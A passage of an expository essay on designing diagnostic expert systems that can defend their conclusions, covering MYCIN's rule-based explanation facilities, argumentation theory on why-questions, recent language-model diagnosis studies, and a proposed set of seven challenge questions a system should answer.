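# Designing a diagnostic expert system that can defend its conclusions

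## What a diagnostic expert system is and why it was asked to explain itself

A diagnostic expert system is a computer program that proposes what is wrong with a patient from findings, which are recorded facts such as symptoms, signs the physician observes, test results and items of history. The best-known early example is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise physicians on which bacteria were probably causing an infection and which drugs to give. It used several hundred if-then rules. Later systems calculate with probabilities or use patterns learned from past cases. The newest are large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text and answer in prose.

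In *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, MYCIN's builders define an expert system as a program that should solve complex problems at an expert's level, be understandable, and take in new knowledge easily. Making a program understandable turned out to be a research problem of its own. Designers have to decide what a physician may ask about a diagnosis and what the program must have stored to answer.

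### Reasoning from findings to a disease

A physician sees only the findings a disease produces and has to infer the disease from them. These findings seldom point to just one disease. Fever occurs in many illnesses, and even a distinctive set of symptoms usually leaves a few rival diagnoses, meaning other diseases that could explain some or all of the same findings. A diagnosis is therefore a hypothesis that remains open to challenge.

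Philosophers call this kind of reasoning "inference to the best explanation", which means accepting a hypothesis because it explains the findings better than its rivals do. The conclusion can be false even when every finding is accurate, because the patient may have a disease that nobody considered.

The word "explanation" has two senses in this field that are easy to confuse. A disease explains a patient's symptoms, and a program explains to its user how it arrived at that disease. Lacave and Díez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, point out that builders of rule-based systems do not count the first as an explanation facility, because finding the disease that accounts for the evidence is the system's job. They use the term for the separate part that answers users' questions about the reasoning. A program can diagnose well and still give no useful answer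 to a physician who doubts the result.

### The parts of a rule-based system

MYCIN's construction is worth describing in some detail because its explanations came directly from it. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) divides a rule-based system into a set of rules, a data base and a rule interpreter. The rules, together with general facts such as which body sites are normally sterile, make up the knowledge base. The facts of the case are what the physician has entered about this patient and what the program has concluded so far. The interpreter applies the rules to the facts.

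Under RULE009, for example, if an organism's gram stain is negative and its shape is coccus (round), there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism is Neisseria, the genus that includes the cause of meningococcal meningitis. The gram stain is a laboratory dye test that sorts bacteria into two large groups. The .8 is a certainty factor, MYCIN's number for how strongly evidence supports or opposes a conclusion; it is not a probability.

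The program stores each rule as code in LISP, a programming language, but it can also print the rule in English. The designers composed all the rules from about 60 standard components and gave each component an English template, so nobody had to write a description by hand for a new rule made of old components. This saved work as the rule set grew from 200 to almost 500.

The interpreter works mainly by backward chaining, which means that it starts from a question it has to settle and looks for rules that could settle it. (Forward chaining goes the other way, from the known facts to whatever follows from them.) Suppose the goal is to identify an organism grown from a patient's blood:

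1. The interpreter fetches every rule whose conclusion concerns the identity of an organism. RULE009 is among them.
2. It takes the first condition of RULE009 and looks for the gram stain among the facts of the case.
3. If the gram stain is missing, finding it becomes a new, subordinate goal. The interpreter either derives the fact from other rules or puts a question to the physician.
4. With the gram stain settled as negative, it moves to the second condition, the shape. If the organism turns out to be a rod, RULE009 fails. If it is a coccus, the program records Neisseria with its certainty factor.
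5. In either case the interpreter goes on to the other rules about identity, because hardly any single rule is conclusive.

The third step can repeat many times, because finding one missing fact can require a rule that depends on another. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* describes how the program decides when to question the physician. It requests laboratory results immediately, but tries its own rules first when a clinician would also have to infer the answer, such as whether an organism is a contaminant. If the physician replies "unknown" and no other rule can supply the fact, the interpreter ignores the rule that needed it and continues.

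*The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* gives a practical reason for working backward. The designers wanted physicians to be able to answer in a word or so, without learning a special input language and without the program having to interpret free text. This choice also made explanation easy. The program asked each question because some rule needed the answer, so displaying that rule gave a rough reason for the question. In *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, van Melle calls this a first approximation to an explanation, which seems about right.

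MYCIN's first procedure for choosing drugs was ordinary program code instead of rules, so the explanation facility could not justify a choice of drug in the way it justified a diagnosis. William Clancey, then a doctoral student on the project, later redesigned the procedure so that the facility could justify those choices too. An explanation facility can use only the material that its designers have stored in a readable form, and adding that material later may mean rebuilding the system.

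### Why the designers wanted explanations

*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter of the 1984 book in which MYCIN's builders looked back on the project, lists the ability to defend advice among the early goals but says that explanation was not a primary focus of the original conception. The idea grew gradually, and the builders could no longer recall exactly when anyone first put it into words. They had written it down by October 1973, when their first grant application promised a component that would justify specific recommendations for treatment.

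The first working explanation feature was a command called RULE, which displayed the rule in use. Edward Shortliffe, whose dissertation grew out of the project, added it so that he could find faults in the program. At the weekly research meetings, the group realised that the same display, put into English, would show a physician why the program needed an answer.

Gorry, who worked with a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, strengthened the case for explanation in a 1973 essay about that group's program for diagnosing acute renal failure. The program used decision analysis, which chooses actions by weighing the probabilities and values of their outcomes. It made good decisions, but Gorry doubted that this was enough. He argued that experts could use and improve a program directly only if it showed the steps of a deduction and the facts behind them in terms a physician could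 understand, so that the expert could correct any wrong step. The Stanford group admitted that their RULE command did not meet this standard.

Physicians had tended to reject earlier decision aids, and the designers' impression was that they preferred a tool to an all-knowing machine that presents its conclusions as dogma. By 1974 the designers had listed seven prerequisites for a consultation program that physicians would accept. One was that the program should reveal enough of its reasoning for the physician to decide whether to follow its recommendation.

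The case for explanation rested at first only on intuition. Almost ten years later the group surveyed 200 physicians, who ranked high-quality explanation first among the requirements for a consultation program. The survey recorded what physicians said they wanted, but did not show whether explanations improve their decisions. Darlington's short 2008 history cites later research in which users were more likely to follow a system's recommendations when it explained them, which is beneficial only if the recommendations are right.

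Lacave and Díez put the case better because they cover both possibilities. Without an explanation, users cannot reject a wrong recommendation, and they hesitate to accept a right one. Exposing errors and winning acceptance are different design goals. An explanation meant to win acceptance can be fluent and selective, but one meant to expose errors also has to show the weak steps, including those that make the program look bad. MYCIN's builders wanted both, and openly named persuasion among their reasons for explanation. Yet they also observed that the physician carries the moral and legal responsibility for acting on the advice. That is a reason to put exposing errors first, since a physician who has to answer for a decision needs to know where it could be wrong.

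### Fifty years of explanation facilities

A system's ability to explain its conclusions depends on its trace, the record it keeps of the steps it took to reach them. The trace has changed with each generation of systems but has not always improved.

The earliest explanations, in Bleich's 1972 program for electrolyte and acid-base disorders, were "canned text". The programmer guessed what users would ask and wrote the replies in advance. Such a program keeps no record of its reasoning beyond the values of some variables, and it cannot answer questions the programmer did not foresee.

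MYCIN's RULE command followed in 1973. Over the next two years Randall Davis extended it into two commands, WHY and HOW, which let a physician trace the reasoning up towards the program's overall goal or down towards the evidence. Both commands used a record called the history tree, which listed each goal the program had pursued and each rule it had tried. It also showed whether each rule had succeeded and, if not, which condition had failed.

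Around 1980 the Stanford group reviewed cases in which MYCIN had answered questions badly. Some failures occurred because the rules didn't include the reasons their conclusions followed from their conditions. Others occurred because the program treated every question as if it were the first in the conversation. The group also found simple questions that could mean four or five different things depending on who was asking. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) worked on fitting explanations to different users. In 1983, Clancey's *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* and William Swartout's program XPLAIN addressed the missing justifications. Systems of this kind record the medical knowledge or strategy behind their steps as well as the steps themselves. Research on dialogue took longer to mature. The systems by Johanna Moore and Alison Cawsey that Lacave and Díez describe date mostly from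 the 1990s, and they also record the conversation so far and what the user seems to know.

Probabilistic systems matured over the same years. The usual form is a Bayesian network, a graph whose nodes stand for diseases and findings and whose links carry probabilities. Its record consists of that graph and the probabilities before and after each finding, so it has no chain of rules to show the user. Lacave and Díez, who were building such a network for prostate cancer, thought the graph was itself a powerful explanation but found these systems well behind the rule-based ones in conversing with users. In 2004 they judged that most expert systems of the day explained themselves less well than MYCIN had.

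Learned classifiers came next, including the neural networks that spread through medical imaging in the 2010s. Developers fit such a program to thousands of labelled cases. It leaves a record of numerical weights and an output score, with no step that a physician could dispute.

### What diagnostic language models do now

Language models can write out their reasoning in sentences, which seems at first to undo that loss, and they can gather findings one at a time, much as MYCIN did. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested 32 models on this kind of task. Each model received a clinical scenario, could request one more piece of information per turn, and then had to give a diagnosis, weigh the alternatives and recommend treatment. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had an overall accuracy of 68.1 percent, and the average was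 56.3 percent.

The 32 models averaged 66.6 percent on the diagnosis itself but only 43.6 percent on differential reasoning, the weighing of one possible disease against another, which was every model's weakest component. A language model marked the answers, and the researchers checked its marking against a single haematologist's, so the exact figures deserve some caution. They will also date quickly, because newer models scored higher. The gap between the two scores is harder to dismiss because it appeared in both strong and weak models. If justifying a diagnosis means showing why it is more likely than the alternatives, these models were worst at justifying their answers.

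Older methods have not disappeared either. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) reports a randomized trial of a language model as an aid to physicians. It cites a 2026 benchmarking paper in the *European Journal of Human Genetics* whose title states that language models have not reached the accuracy of traditional rare-disease tools. Published comparisons tend to lag behind the newest models, so that ranking may not last. For now, though, a designer cannot assume that the latest kind of system is the most accurate for every class of disease.

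When a language model leaves a record of its reasoning, that record is a passage of prose. Of the 32 models, 23 gave at least partial access to their reasoning traces and nine gave none. MYCIN's history tree was a different kind of record. The interpreter wrote an entry in the tree because it had tried a rule, so an entry marked "succeeded" meant that the rule had contributed its conclusion. A language model produces its reasoning text by the same process that produces its answer, one word after another. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026), whose subtitle includes the phrase "competence without consistency", analyses 750 such traces, which five models wrote about published diagnostic cases, each in a single pass from one prompt. A physician reading one of these traces gets something far more fluent than a list of rules, but has no guarantee that the steps on the page produced the diagnosis.

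## Telling a challenge to the diagnosis from other kinds of question

A language model will reply fluently to almost any question, and MYCIN's explanation facility also accepted many kinds of question. Whether a reply defends the diagnosis depends first on what the physician was asking. A physician who types "Why anemia?" may doubt the diagnosis, or may accept it and want to know what caused the anemia. A paragraph about the causes of anemia would help only a physician who already accepts the diagnosis.

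A challenge is a question that asks for reasons to accept the diagnosis. A designer who wants to require a system to justify its diagnoses has to distinguish challenges from questions about what a word means, questions that test someone's knowledge, and questions about treatment. The wording of a question often does little to show which kind it is.

### Two kinds of why-question

In *A new dialectical theory of explanation*, the philosopher Douglas Walton (2004) tells an argument from an explanation by asking whether the statement at issue is an accepted fact or in doubt. Reasons offered for an accepted fact explain it, and reasons offered for a doubtful statement argue for it. One of his examples is that cows can digest grass because they have a long digestive system with enzymes that break the grass down. This is an explanation because nobody doubts that cows can digest grass.

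The same test works for questions about a patient. A doctor who asks "Why is her urine dark?" wants an explanation, because anyone can see that it is dark, but one who asks "Why do you think she has anemia?" wants an argument, because the doctor has not yet accepted that she does.

Walton finds much the same distinction in a 1970 book by the logician Charles Hamblin. When a why-question asks for an argument, the respondent must supply premises that lead by a correct chain of inference to the statement in question. The respondent must also be committed to those premises, or be able to become committed to them. A commitment is a statement that someone in a dialogue must defend or withdraw. A why-question can also ask for an explanation, but Walton thinks the function of this kind is harder to express in a formal system. Bex and Walton (2011), in *Combining Explanation and Argumentation in Dialogue*,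 add that Hamblin's own formal system allows only the kind that asks for an argument. Under his rules, someone could challenge a diagnosis but couldn't ask for an explanation of why the patient's urine was dark.

Walton does not claim that his test settles every case. He says that no criterion works mechanically on ordinary language, because arguments and explanations differ in how the speaker is using the reasons. Words such as "thus" and "therefore" appear in both. In a diagnostic system, the program has concluded that the patient has anemia, but the physician may not have. Whether "Why anemia?" is a challenge depends on whether the physician doubts the diagnosis, and the program cannot determine that from the words alone.

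Bex and Walton's remedy is to ask the questioner which kind of question they meant. MYCIN had a simpler one. According to Scott and colleagues, it began its reply to the WHY command by restating the question as it had interpreted it. This added only one line to the screen, and a physician could then spot a misreading.

### A doctor who suspects leukemia

Bodlović, Lewiński and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Dialogues and Digital Medicine*, work through a conversation in which a request for an explanation turns into a challenge. The patient is a 32-year-old woman who has had cerebral palsy since birth. She comes to the emergency department with a high fever and a dry cough after a few days of dark urine. Her white blood cell count is high, at 16,900 per cubic millimetre. Many of her red cells are spherical, and the blood sample contains no blasts, the immature cells that doctors look for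 when they suspect acute leukemia.

The doctor begins by asking the system why a patient with this age, sex and history has these symptoms. The system replies that she has autoimmune hemolytic anemia associated with a respiratory infection. In this disease, the immune system destroys the body's own red blood cells. So far the exchange is an explanation in Walton's sense, because nobody disputes the changes in her urine, the fever or the cough, and the disease accounts for them.

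In the third move, the doctor asks why it should be anemia and adds, "What about acute leukemia?" Leukemia would also explain the dark urine, the fever and the cough. The diagnosis itself is now in doubt. The system answers that anemia is the best explanation of the symptoms, and the doctor asks why it is better than leukemia. In the sixth and last move, the system replies that anemia explains all the symptoms, whereas leukemia doesn't explain the absence of blasts in the blood or the presence of panagglutinin, an antibody that makes red cells from any person clump together.

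The exchange shifts from using the disease to explain the symptoms to using the symptoms to justify the diagnosis. Bodlović and colleagues place this shift at the doctor's mention of leukemia. The system's first defence, "anemia is the best explanation", is weak because it only restates the conclusion. The doctor has to ask again to get the two blood findings, which are the only part of the defence that anyone could check. A well-designed system would give them straight away.

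A sceptic might object that this reasoning is circular, because the anemia explains the findings and the findings support the diagnosis of anemia. Bex and Walton examine a similar pattern in a conversation about a town's old warehouses. One speaker argues that the warehouses are architecturally valuable because old buildings give the town its character, and later explains the town's character by the value of the warehouses. Bex and Walton judge this circle harmless because the other speaker had already agreed about the town's character and only wanted to understand it, so nobody was using the conclusion to prove its own premise.

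The woman's blood results are also independent of the diagnosis, because the laboratory obtained them without assuming that she had anemia. The reasoning would be viciously circular if the program had filled in a missing result with the value expected in anemia and then counted that result as evidence. If the system records where each finding came from, the doctor can rule this out.

Bodlović and colleagues wrote the conversation around a published case, and they note that it could go differently. No doctor or program took part, so the conversation isn't evidence of how often doctors challenge a system in this way. MYCIN's designers expected such challenges to be common. Scott and colleagues thought some users would want to check how much the program knew, but that most questions would be requests to justify particular decisions.

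### Whether the doctor wants justification or understanding

In Walton's theory, a successful explanation transfers understanding from one party to another. If doctors consult a diagnostic system to gain understanding, its designers should judge its answers by how much the doctors learn. Bodlović and colleagues argue that doctors typically want justification instead. On that view, designers should judge the answers by how well they support the diagnosis for the particular patient.

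The argument relies on the philosopher Alison Hills's demanding sense of "understanding". Someone who understands why these findings point to anemia can also reason correctly about similar cases and work out what would follow if a finding were different. Suppose the doctor asks whether the diagnosis would change if the woman had been a drug addict long ago, or if she also had night sweats, neither of which is true of her. The answers might teach the doctor something about anemia, but they would not help diagnose the woman in the emergency department.

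Understanding is also compatible with faults that a diagnosis should not have. Some philosophers hold that people can understand something through a false theory, so a doctor might come to understand the symptoms through a wrong diagnosis. Bodlović and colleagues also imagine a system that reaches the right diagnosis only because it overlooks a relevant but misleading symptom. The system could still count as understanding why the diagnosis is true, although it had no good reason to leave the symptom out. A doctor would want to know about that omission. If the doctor's own diagnosis differs from the system's, the doctor cannot interpret the disagreement without knowing whether the system considered the same evidence.

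Bodlović and colleagues then qualify their case by accepting that understanding is sometimes necessary, but as a means of choosing the right diagnosis. A doctor who could not say what the diagnosis would be for a 32-year-old man or a 62-year-old woman may not know what age and sex contribute, and so may misjudge the evidence about the actual patient. Rejecting leukemia takes the same skill, because the doctor has to work out what the patient's blood should show if she had leukemia and compare this with what it does show.

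Their last qualification concerns a system that infers the correct diagnosis from this woman's symptoms by luck and would have been wrong with any other set. By a common philosophical standard, its conclusion lacks justification, even though the system may understand this one case. A doctor treating only this patient might not care about the lack of justification. Bodlović and colleagues conclude that justification and understanding both serve the goal of an accurate diagnosis, and that a doctor might sometimes prefer understanding if demanding justification would mean rejecting a correct answer.

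The luck example weakens their main argument less than they suggest, because it assumes that the diagnosis is correct, which is what the doctor is trying to find out. A doctor who learned that the system failed on nearly every other patient would have good reason to distrust it on this one. But whatever the system's record, the doctor can check that the blood contains panagglutinin and no blasts, and can judge what those facts imply. The example therefore shows that good reasons can come from an unreliable source, which is why a system should state its reasons in a form that a doctor can check independently.

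In *What do you base that conclusion on?*, Berman (2026) studied real conversations in which experts explained medical judgements in clinics without AI, and lay people explained judgements with AI assistance. People often explained a judgement by arguing for it, and they often left a premise unstated. This fits the view that much of what doctors call explanation is argument. A designer therefore cannot sort questions by looking for the word "explain", because a physician who says "explain this diagnosis" may well be challenging it.

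### Clarification, examination and treatment

A doctor who requests clarification wants to know what an expression means. Bodlović and colleagues imagine a system that defends a diagnosis using a statistical term the doctor does not know. The system can explain in plain words that the software allows for the possibility that a measured value differs from the true one. MYCIN offered similar help with its own questions. According to van Melle, a physician who found a question unclear could request a rephrasing with a list of sample responses. Every system should offer this kind of help, but it does not defend the diagnosis, because a doctor may understand every word of an answer and still find that the diagnosis depends on a correlation that makes no apparent medical sense.

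Examination questions test what somebody knows, but they can be worded exactly like a challenge. GUIDON, a tutoring program that William Clancey built on MYCIN's rules in the late 1970s, asked such questions. The student played the consultant on a case that MYCIN had already worked through. In one session the student correctly said that a patient's infection was bacterial, and GUIDON asked which facts of the case showed this. It accepted three of the student's factors, including the protein in the cerebrospinal fluid, rejected another as irrelevant, and listed several that the student had missed. Then it asked which facts showed that the infection was not viral.

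A doubtful physician could put both questions to a diagnostic system as challenges. GUIDON asked them as tests, because it already had MYCIN's answers and was checking whether the student could produce them. Telling a challenge from a test therefore requires asking whether the questioner already has the answer, in addition to Walton's question about doubt.

Clancey had expected to reuse MYCIN's explanation facility for teaching. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* he recalls being completely surprised by how little it could do for a student, and blames the lack of a clear idea of what an explanation was supposed to convey. A tutor has to track what the student knows and decide what to present next, but neither ability helps justify a particular diagnosis.

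Researchers often test medical AI as if it were taking an exam. *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (2026), a paper on interactive diagnosis, includes a prompt that tells the model to act as a doctor answering entrance exam questions, reason internally, and return only a letter from A to D. This makes accuracy easy to score, but it gives a physician no reasoning to dispute.

In *CasiMedicos-Arg* (2024), Sviridova, Yeginbergen and colleagues object that research on medical question answering has concentrated on correct exam answers, although doctors also have to argue for their answers. They used material from CasiMedicos, a project in which volunteer doctors comment on the Spanish exam for entry to specialist training. *Explanatory Argument Extraction of Correct Answers in Resident Medical Exams* (2023), which used the same material, was meant to help future doctors prepare for that exam. The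 anemia case also began as an exam question in this collection. It became a challenge only when Bodlović and colleagues imagined a doctor with a patient to diagnose.

The commentaries nevertheless contain much of what a good answer to a challenge needs. Across 558 cases, Sviridova and colleagues marked 2,431 links in which one statement supports another and 1,106 in which one attacks another. Almost a third of the links were attacks, as one would expect from doctors who had to explain why the other options were wrong.

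Treatment questions are about what to do for the patient. When asked how to treat meningococcal bacteremia, a bloodstream infection, MYCIN printed six drugs in order of effectiveness, starting with penicillin. The list was based on the assumption that the patient had the infection, so it could have been excellent even if the diagnosis was wrong.

Other cases are harder to separate. Sviridova and colleagues reproduce a question about a three-year-old girl with early breast development, in which the options include regular follow-up and a hormone treatment. The commenting doctor rules out the hormone treatment because it is for central precocious puberty, which the girl's bone age and ultrasound do not suggest. The doctor thus answers a question about treatment partly by arguing about the diagnosis. A system that receives such a question should answer the diagnostic part as a challenge and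 address matters such as side effects and dose separately, because they need their own evidence.

### Sorting ten sample questions

MYCIN's question answerer accepted all these kinds of question through the same channel. It compared each one with about 50 stored patterns to decide which part of the program should reply. The designers required the physician to name an object, such as ORGANISM-1, when asking about the current patient, so that the program could separate these questions from those about medicine in general. This was easy to program, but it sorted questions by where the answer was stored. A physician who asks "To what class does ORGANISM-1 belong?" names an object in the case but requests only a result and gives no sign of doubting it.

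The table sorts ten questions by what the questioner wants. The first six are Scott and colleagues' examples for MYCIN, some lightly reworded, and the others come from GUIDON or the anemia case.

| Question | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How do you know that ORGANISM-1 is E. coli? | Challenge | The physician wants grounds for the conclusion. |
| Why did you rule out streptococcus? | Challenge | The physician still regards streptococcus as possible. |
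| Did you consider that the patient is a compromised host? | Challenge | The program may have overlooked a finding. |
| Is blood a sterile site? | Examination | The question checks the program's general knowledge and concerns no patient. |
| What dosage of streptomycin do you generally recommend? | Treatment | The answer would be the same whatever this patient has. |
| To what class does ORGANISM-1 belong? | Request for a result | The physician has not yet heard the conclusion, so cannot doubt it. |
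| Which facts show that the infection is bacterial? (GUIDON to a student) | Examination | The program already has the answer. |
| Why does the patient have dark urine? | Request for an explanation | Everyone accepts that the urine is dark. |
| What about acute leukemia? | Challenge | The doctor proposes a rival diagnosis. |
| What is panagglutinin? | Clarification | The doctor wants the meaning of a word. |

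Some of these verdicts depend on context. A physician who has just read that a blood culture came from a sterile source might ask whether blood is a sterile site because they doubt a conclusion based on it. The previous exchange would show that the question is a challenge, although its wording alone would not.

### Questions that could go either way

A tutor might ask "Would the diagnosis be different if the patient were a man?" to test a doctor's grasp of the disease. A doctor might ask the system the same question to find out whether the patient's sex influenced the result. If the system replies that it would have diagnosed leukemia in a man with identical findings, it must justify the difference. The question then counts as a challenge, because the answer could change the doctor's confidence in the diagnosis of this woman.

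Bodlović and colleagues treat the question of whether night sweats would change the diagnosis as useless, because the patient in their example has none. In a real emergency department, however, perhaps nobody has asked her about them. The question then has a practical use, because the answer tells the doctor whether to go back and ask.

Answering a challenge can also require clarification. A doctor who has never heard of panagglutinin cannot judge whether its presence counts against leukemia, so the system should define the word and then answer the doctor's original question. A physician who reads MYCIN's .8 as a probability will also challenge the wrong claim, so the system has to explain the figure before defending it.

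Questions about the harm a mistake would do are the hardest to place. How bad it would be to miss leukemia affects whether the doctor should stop investigating, even though it seems to be a matter for treatment and has no bearing on whether the woman has the disease. Suppose, for illustration, that the system still gives leukemia a 2 percent chance and that one more test would settle the matter. If missing leukemia would do 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary test, the expected harm of stopping is twice the harm of testing (0.02 × 100), and the doctor should order the test. If missing it would do only ten times as much harm, the expected harm of stopping is a fifth of the harm of testing, and the doctor can reasonably stop.

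"Do we know enough to stop?" is therefore a legitimate challenge, but the answer contains two separate judgements. The 2 percent is a claim about the patient, which the doctor can dispute with evidence, while the factor of 100 is a judgement about harm, with which the doctor or the patient may disagree. If a system says only "no further tests needed", the doctor can't tell whether it found leukemia very unlikely or its designers gave too little weight to the harm of missing it.

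## Drawing up the list of questions the system must answer

The designer has to decide which challenges the system must always be able to answer. Physicians can word a challenge in many ways, so it helps to group challenges by the kind of reason they call for. The seven questions listed below cover what the diagnosis is based on, why that evidence counts, why a rival disease was ranked lower, which findings the diagnosis leaves out or fails to explain, how certain the diagnosis is, what would change it, and whether the system can diagnose this kind of case at all.

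The seven questions draw on work on the logic of diagnosis, questions that philosophers use to test arguments, MYCIN's explanation facility, and research on what users ask. They are not a published standard, and no experiment has tested them as a set. One earlier researcher derived questions specifically for diagnostic systems. His reasoning is the best place to start because it shows how such a list can be finite.

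### Where a diagnosis can go wrong

*Explanation and the Theory of Expert Problem Solving* (Chandrasekaran, 1990) reproduces Michael Tanner's summary of his doctoral dissertation at Ohio State University. Tanner looked for the questions that people can ask a system because it does diagnosis, whatever its internal design. He thought MYCIN's replies didn't answer such questions. When MYCIN displayed a question about whether an infection was hospital-acquired and the physician typed WHY, the program replied that the answer would help determine the organism's category. That reply described the program's next goal, but in Tanner's account the physician wanted to know how the answer would help with the diagnosis, for example by making some disease more plausible.

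He therefore set out the argument that lies behind any diagnosis:

1. The patient has a principal complaint, which is the set of symptoms that the diagnosis must explain.
2. Several diseases might explain it.
3. Some of these drop out, either because they cannot explain the complaint after all or because they are implausible for other reasons.
4. The diagnosis is the best of the plausible diseases that remain.

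If the diagnosis is wrong, at least one of these steps must be wrong. For the woman with suspected anemia, the laboratory might have mixed up two blood samples, in which case part of the complaint was never real. The complaint might be incomplete because nobody included her cough. The candidates might not have included her true disease, or the system might have rejected leukemia by mistake or compared the remaining diseases badly.

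New diseases and tests will keep appearing, but the argument can fail at only a few steps, and three of the seven questions follow almost directly from these. The mixed-up samples call for the grounds question: from which findings, and by which steps, did you reach this diagnosis? The forgotten cough calls for the contrary-findings question: did you take this finding into account, and what does your diagnosis leave unexplained? A missing or wrongly rejected disease calls for the rivals question: why this disease rather than that one?

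Tanner's steps show where an error occurred but not what caused it. If the system rejected leukemia by applying a medically false rule, its reasoning would look correct to anyone who checked only whether it had followed its rules. The list therefore needs a warrant question: why do findings of that kind support that diagnosis?

Chandrasekaran treats the justification of a system's knowledge as a separate type of explanation, and illustrates it with an invented exchange about cholestasis, a reduced flow of bile. The system bases the diagnosis on high blood bilirubin, jaundice and X-rays that suggest an obstruction. An unsatisfied user may then ask why high bilirubin indicates cholestasis. Unlike the first answer, which depends on this patient's findings, the answer to this question would be the same for any patient. A system can therefore answer the grounds question perfectly and still be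 unable to answer the warrant question.

### Critical questions from argumentation theory

Philosophers who study everyday argument attach a set of critical questions to each common type of argument. In a 2001 article, Walton proposes four for inference to the best explanation. He takes guidance from six considerations in a 1994 book by Josephson and Josephson, which he quotes. Four of the six affect how likely a hypothesis is to be true:

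- how decisively it beats the alternatives
- how good it is by itself
- how reliable the data are
- how thoroughly someone has searched for other explanations

The other two are practical. One is the harm of being wrong and the benefit of being right, and the other is how urgently one needs a conclusion when more evidence could be gathered first.

Walton's own questions are shorter. How satisfactory is the explanation in itself? How much better is it than the alternatives so far? How thorough has the search been? Would it be better to continue than to draw a conclusion now? The last one leads to the change question on the list of seven: which further finding would change the diagnosis, and is enough known to stop? Tanner's argument has no obvious place for this question because it describes a completed diagnosis.

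When Walton reduced the Josephsons' six considerations to four questions, he left out the reliability of the data, because his scheme starts from facts that nobody is disputing for the moment. A designer who relied on his questions alone would have no way to detect the mixed-up blood samples, so the Josephsons' longer list is safer for medicine.

Both lists separate how good a hypothesis is from how far it beats its rivals, and a diagnostic system can easily confuse the two. A system that divides 100 percent among the diseases in its knowledge base will always rank one of them first, even if the patient has a disease that isn't included. The confidence question therefore has two parts: how confident is the system in its diagnosis, and what does that figure mean? Even a good answer may not show that the system was suitable for diagnosing this patient.

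The list needs a scope question about whether the system is able to judge this kind of case. It closely resembles one of Walton's six critical questions for arguments from expert opinion, which is whether the matter falls within the source's field. The other five are whether the source is a credible expert, what exactly the source asserted, whether the source is personally reliable, whether other experts agree, and whether evidence supports the assertion. A doctor who accepts a diagnosis without being able to check all the reasoning is relying on something like expert opinion, so the question about the field matters as much for a program as for a consultant.

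By personal reliability, Walton means honesty, which has no exact counterpart in a program. The nearest equivalent is faithfulness, which means that the program's answers report what actually produced its conclusion. All seven answers must be faithful, so faithfulness does not need a separate question.

Walton also argues that, with arguments of the kind discussed here, merely asking the right critical question suspends acceptance until the other party has answered it. By contrast, to weaken an argument based on a sample, an objector has to produce evidence that the sample was too small. On this view, a doctor needs no evidence of leukemia to ask why the system rejected it. The burden of proof seems to belong with the system, since it holds the record of its reasoning and the doctor has to act on the result.

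The list may still be incomplete. Lumer (2022), in *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes*, describes Walton's method as inductive because it abstracts schemes from groups of similar arguments. Someone who collected more arguments might find more questions. Philosophers are still revising the scheme for this type of inference. Wagemans criticised two earlier accounts before proposing a way to assess such arguments in science and medical diagnosis, and Bodlović and Lewiński (2025), in *How do Explanations Justify?*, propose an extended scheme for causal explanations.

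The agreement between Tanner and Walton is weaker evidence than it seems, because John Josephson was the principal investigator of the project Tanner worked on and also co-wrote the 1994 book Walton drew on.

### What designers expected and what users ask

MYCIN's designers based their list of questions on the program itself. Scott and colleagues wanted to give users access to as much of its knowledge as possible, and named nine basic types of explanation. Five concern the program's decisions: how it made one, how it used a piece of information, what it decided about a smaller problem, why it did not use a fact, and why it failed to reach a decision. The other four concern how the consultation was proceeding, such as why the program needed a fact or what it was doing at that moment.

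For questions about a particular patient, they recognised five types:

1. What is the value of some property, such as the identity of an organism?
2. How do you know it?
3. How did you use it?
4. Why didn't you find out about it?
5. What did a particular rule tell you?

The second type corresponds to the grounds question and the third to the first half of the contrary-findings question. The fourth is close to the question of whether enough is known to stop. "Why did you rule out streptococcus?" falls under the second type, because it also concerns an organism's identity. The second type therefore includes two challenges that need different evidence, since answering the grounds question depends on the rules that succeeded, while answering the rivals question depends mostly on the rules that failed.

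Neither list has a question type for whether a rule is medically sound, what a certainty factor means, or whether MYCIN was competent to judge the case. If the designers drew up their types by going through the parts of the program, they could easily have missed these questions, because no part described the limits of the program's knowledge.

Another approach is to collect users' questions. Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025), in *Questions*, summarise a bank of more than 50, in nine categories, that Liao and colleagues published from 2020 onwards. "Why" and "why not" match the grounds and rivals questions. Three categories belong with the change question because they cover how different input would affect the prediction, what would produce a different one and what would leave it unchanged. The performance and training data categories relate to confidence and scope. No category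 covers findings that a prediction leaves unexplained, perhaps because the bank is meant for AI systems in general, many of which predict an outcome but are not meant to explain anything.

A participant in Liao's research who worked on clinical systems reported that doctors wanted "more discussions about the output, rather than how you get there". This is one person's view, but it suggests doctors would be disappointed by a system that could explain only the grounds for its conclusions.

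Fischer and colleagues also propose ten types of question, with medical examples. They want a program to ask doctors these questions, hoping that doctors will think harder before accepting a recommendation. Many of the questions would work just as well if doctors asked them of the system. For example, a doctor could ask which information contradicts the diagnosis, or whether the recommendation would be the same if the patient were five years older.

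One type concerns the cases a system learned from, and here the paper gives a good reason to ask the scope question. Cardiovascular disease produces different symptoms in women and men, but most of the data used to develop these systems came from men, so the systems often misdiagnose women. The researchers have not yet tested their taxonomy and acknowledge that it needs validation.

How often users ask a question is a poor guide to whether it belongs on the list. Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, reports that requests for explanation were common throughout conversations between people but rare when people consulted computers, even in experiments where a hidden person played the part of the computer. One explanation he suggests is that people do not ask for help they do not expect to get. Doctors may seldom ask a system about its scope because no system has given them a useful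 reply.

### The seven questions and the records behind them

Gilbert argued that designers should classify answers instead of questions, because questions such as "Why anemia?" are often ambiguous. He sorted answers by the knowledge they need, using three levels and four kinds. The levels are the particular case, the subject (here, medicine) and the theory behind knowledge of the subject. The kinds are:

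- taxonomic knowledge, about what things there are and how they are related
- formal knowledge, about how the attributes of things are related by analysis
- contingent knowledge, about causes and the order of events
- control knowledge, about the system itself and how it draws inferences

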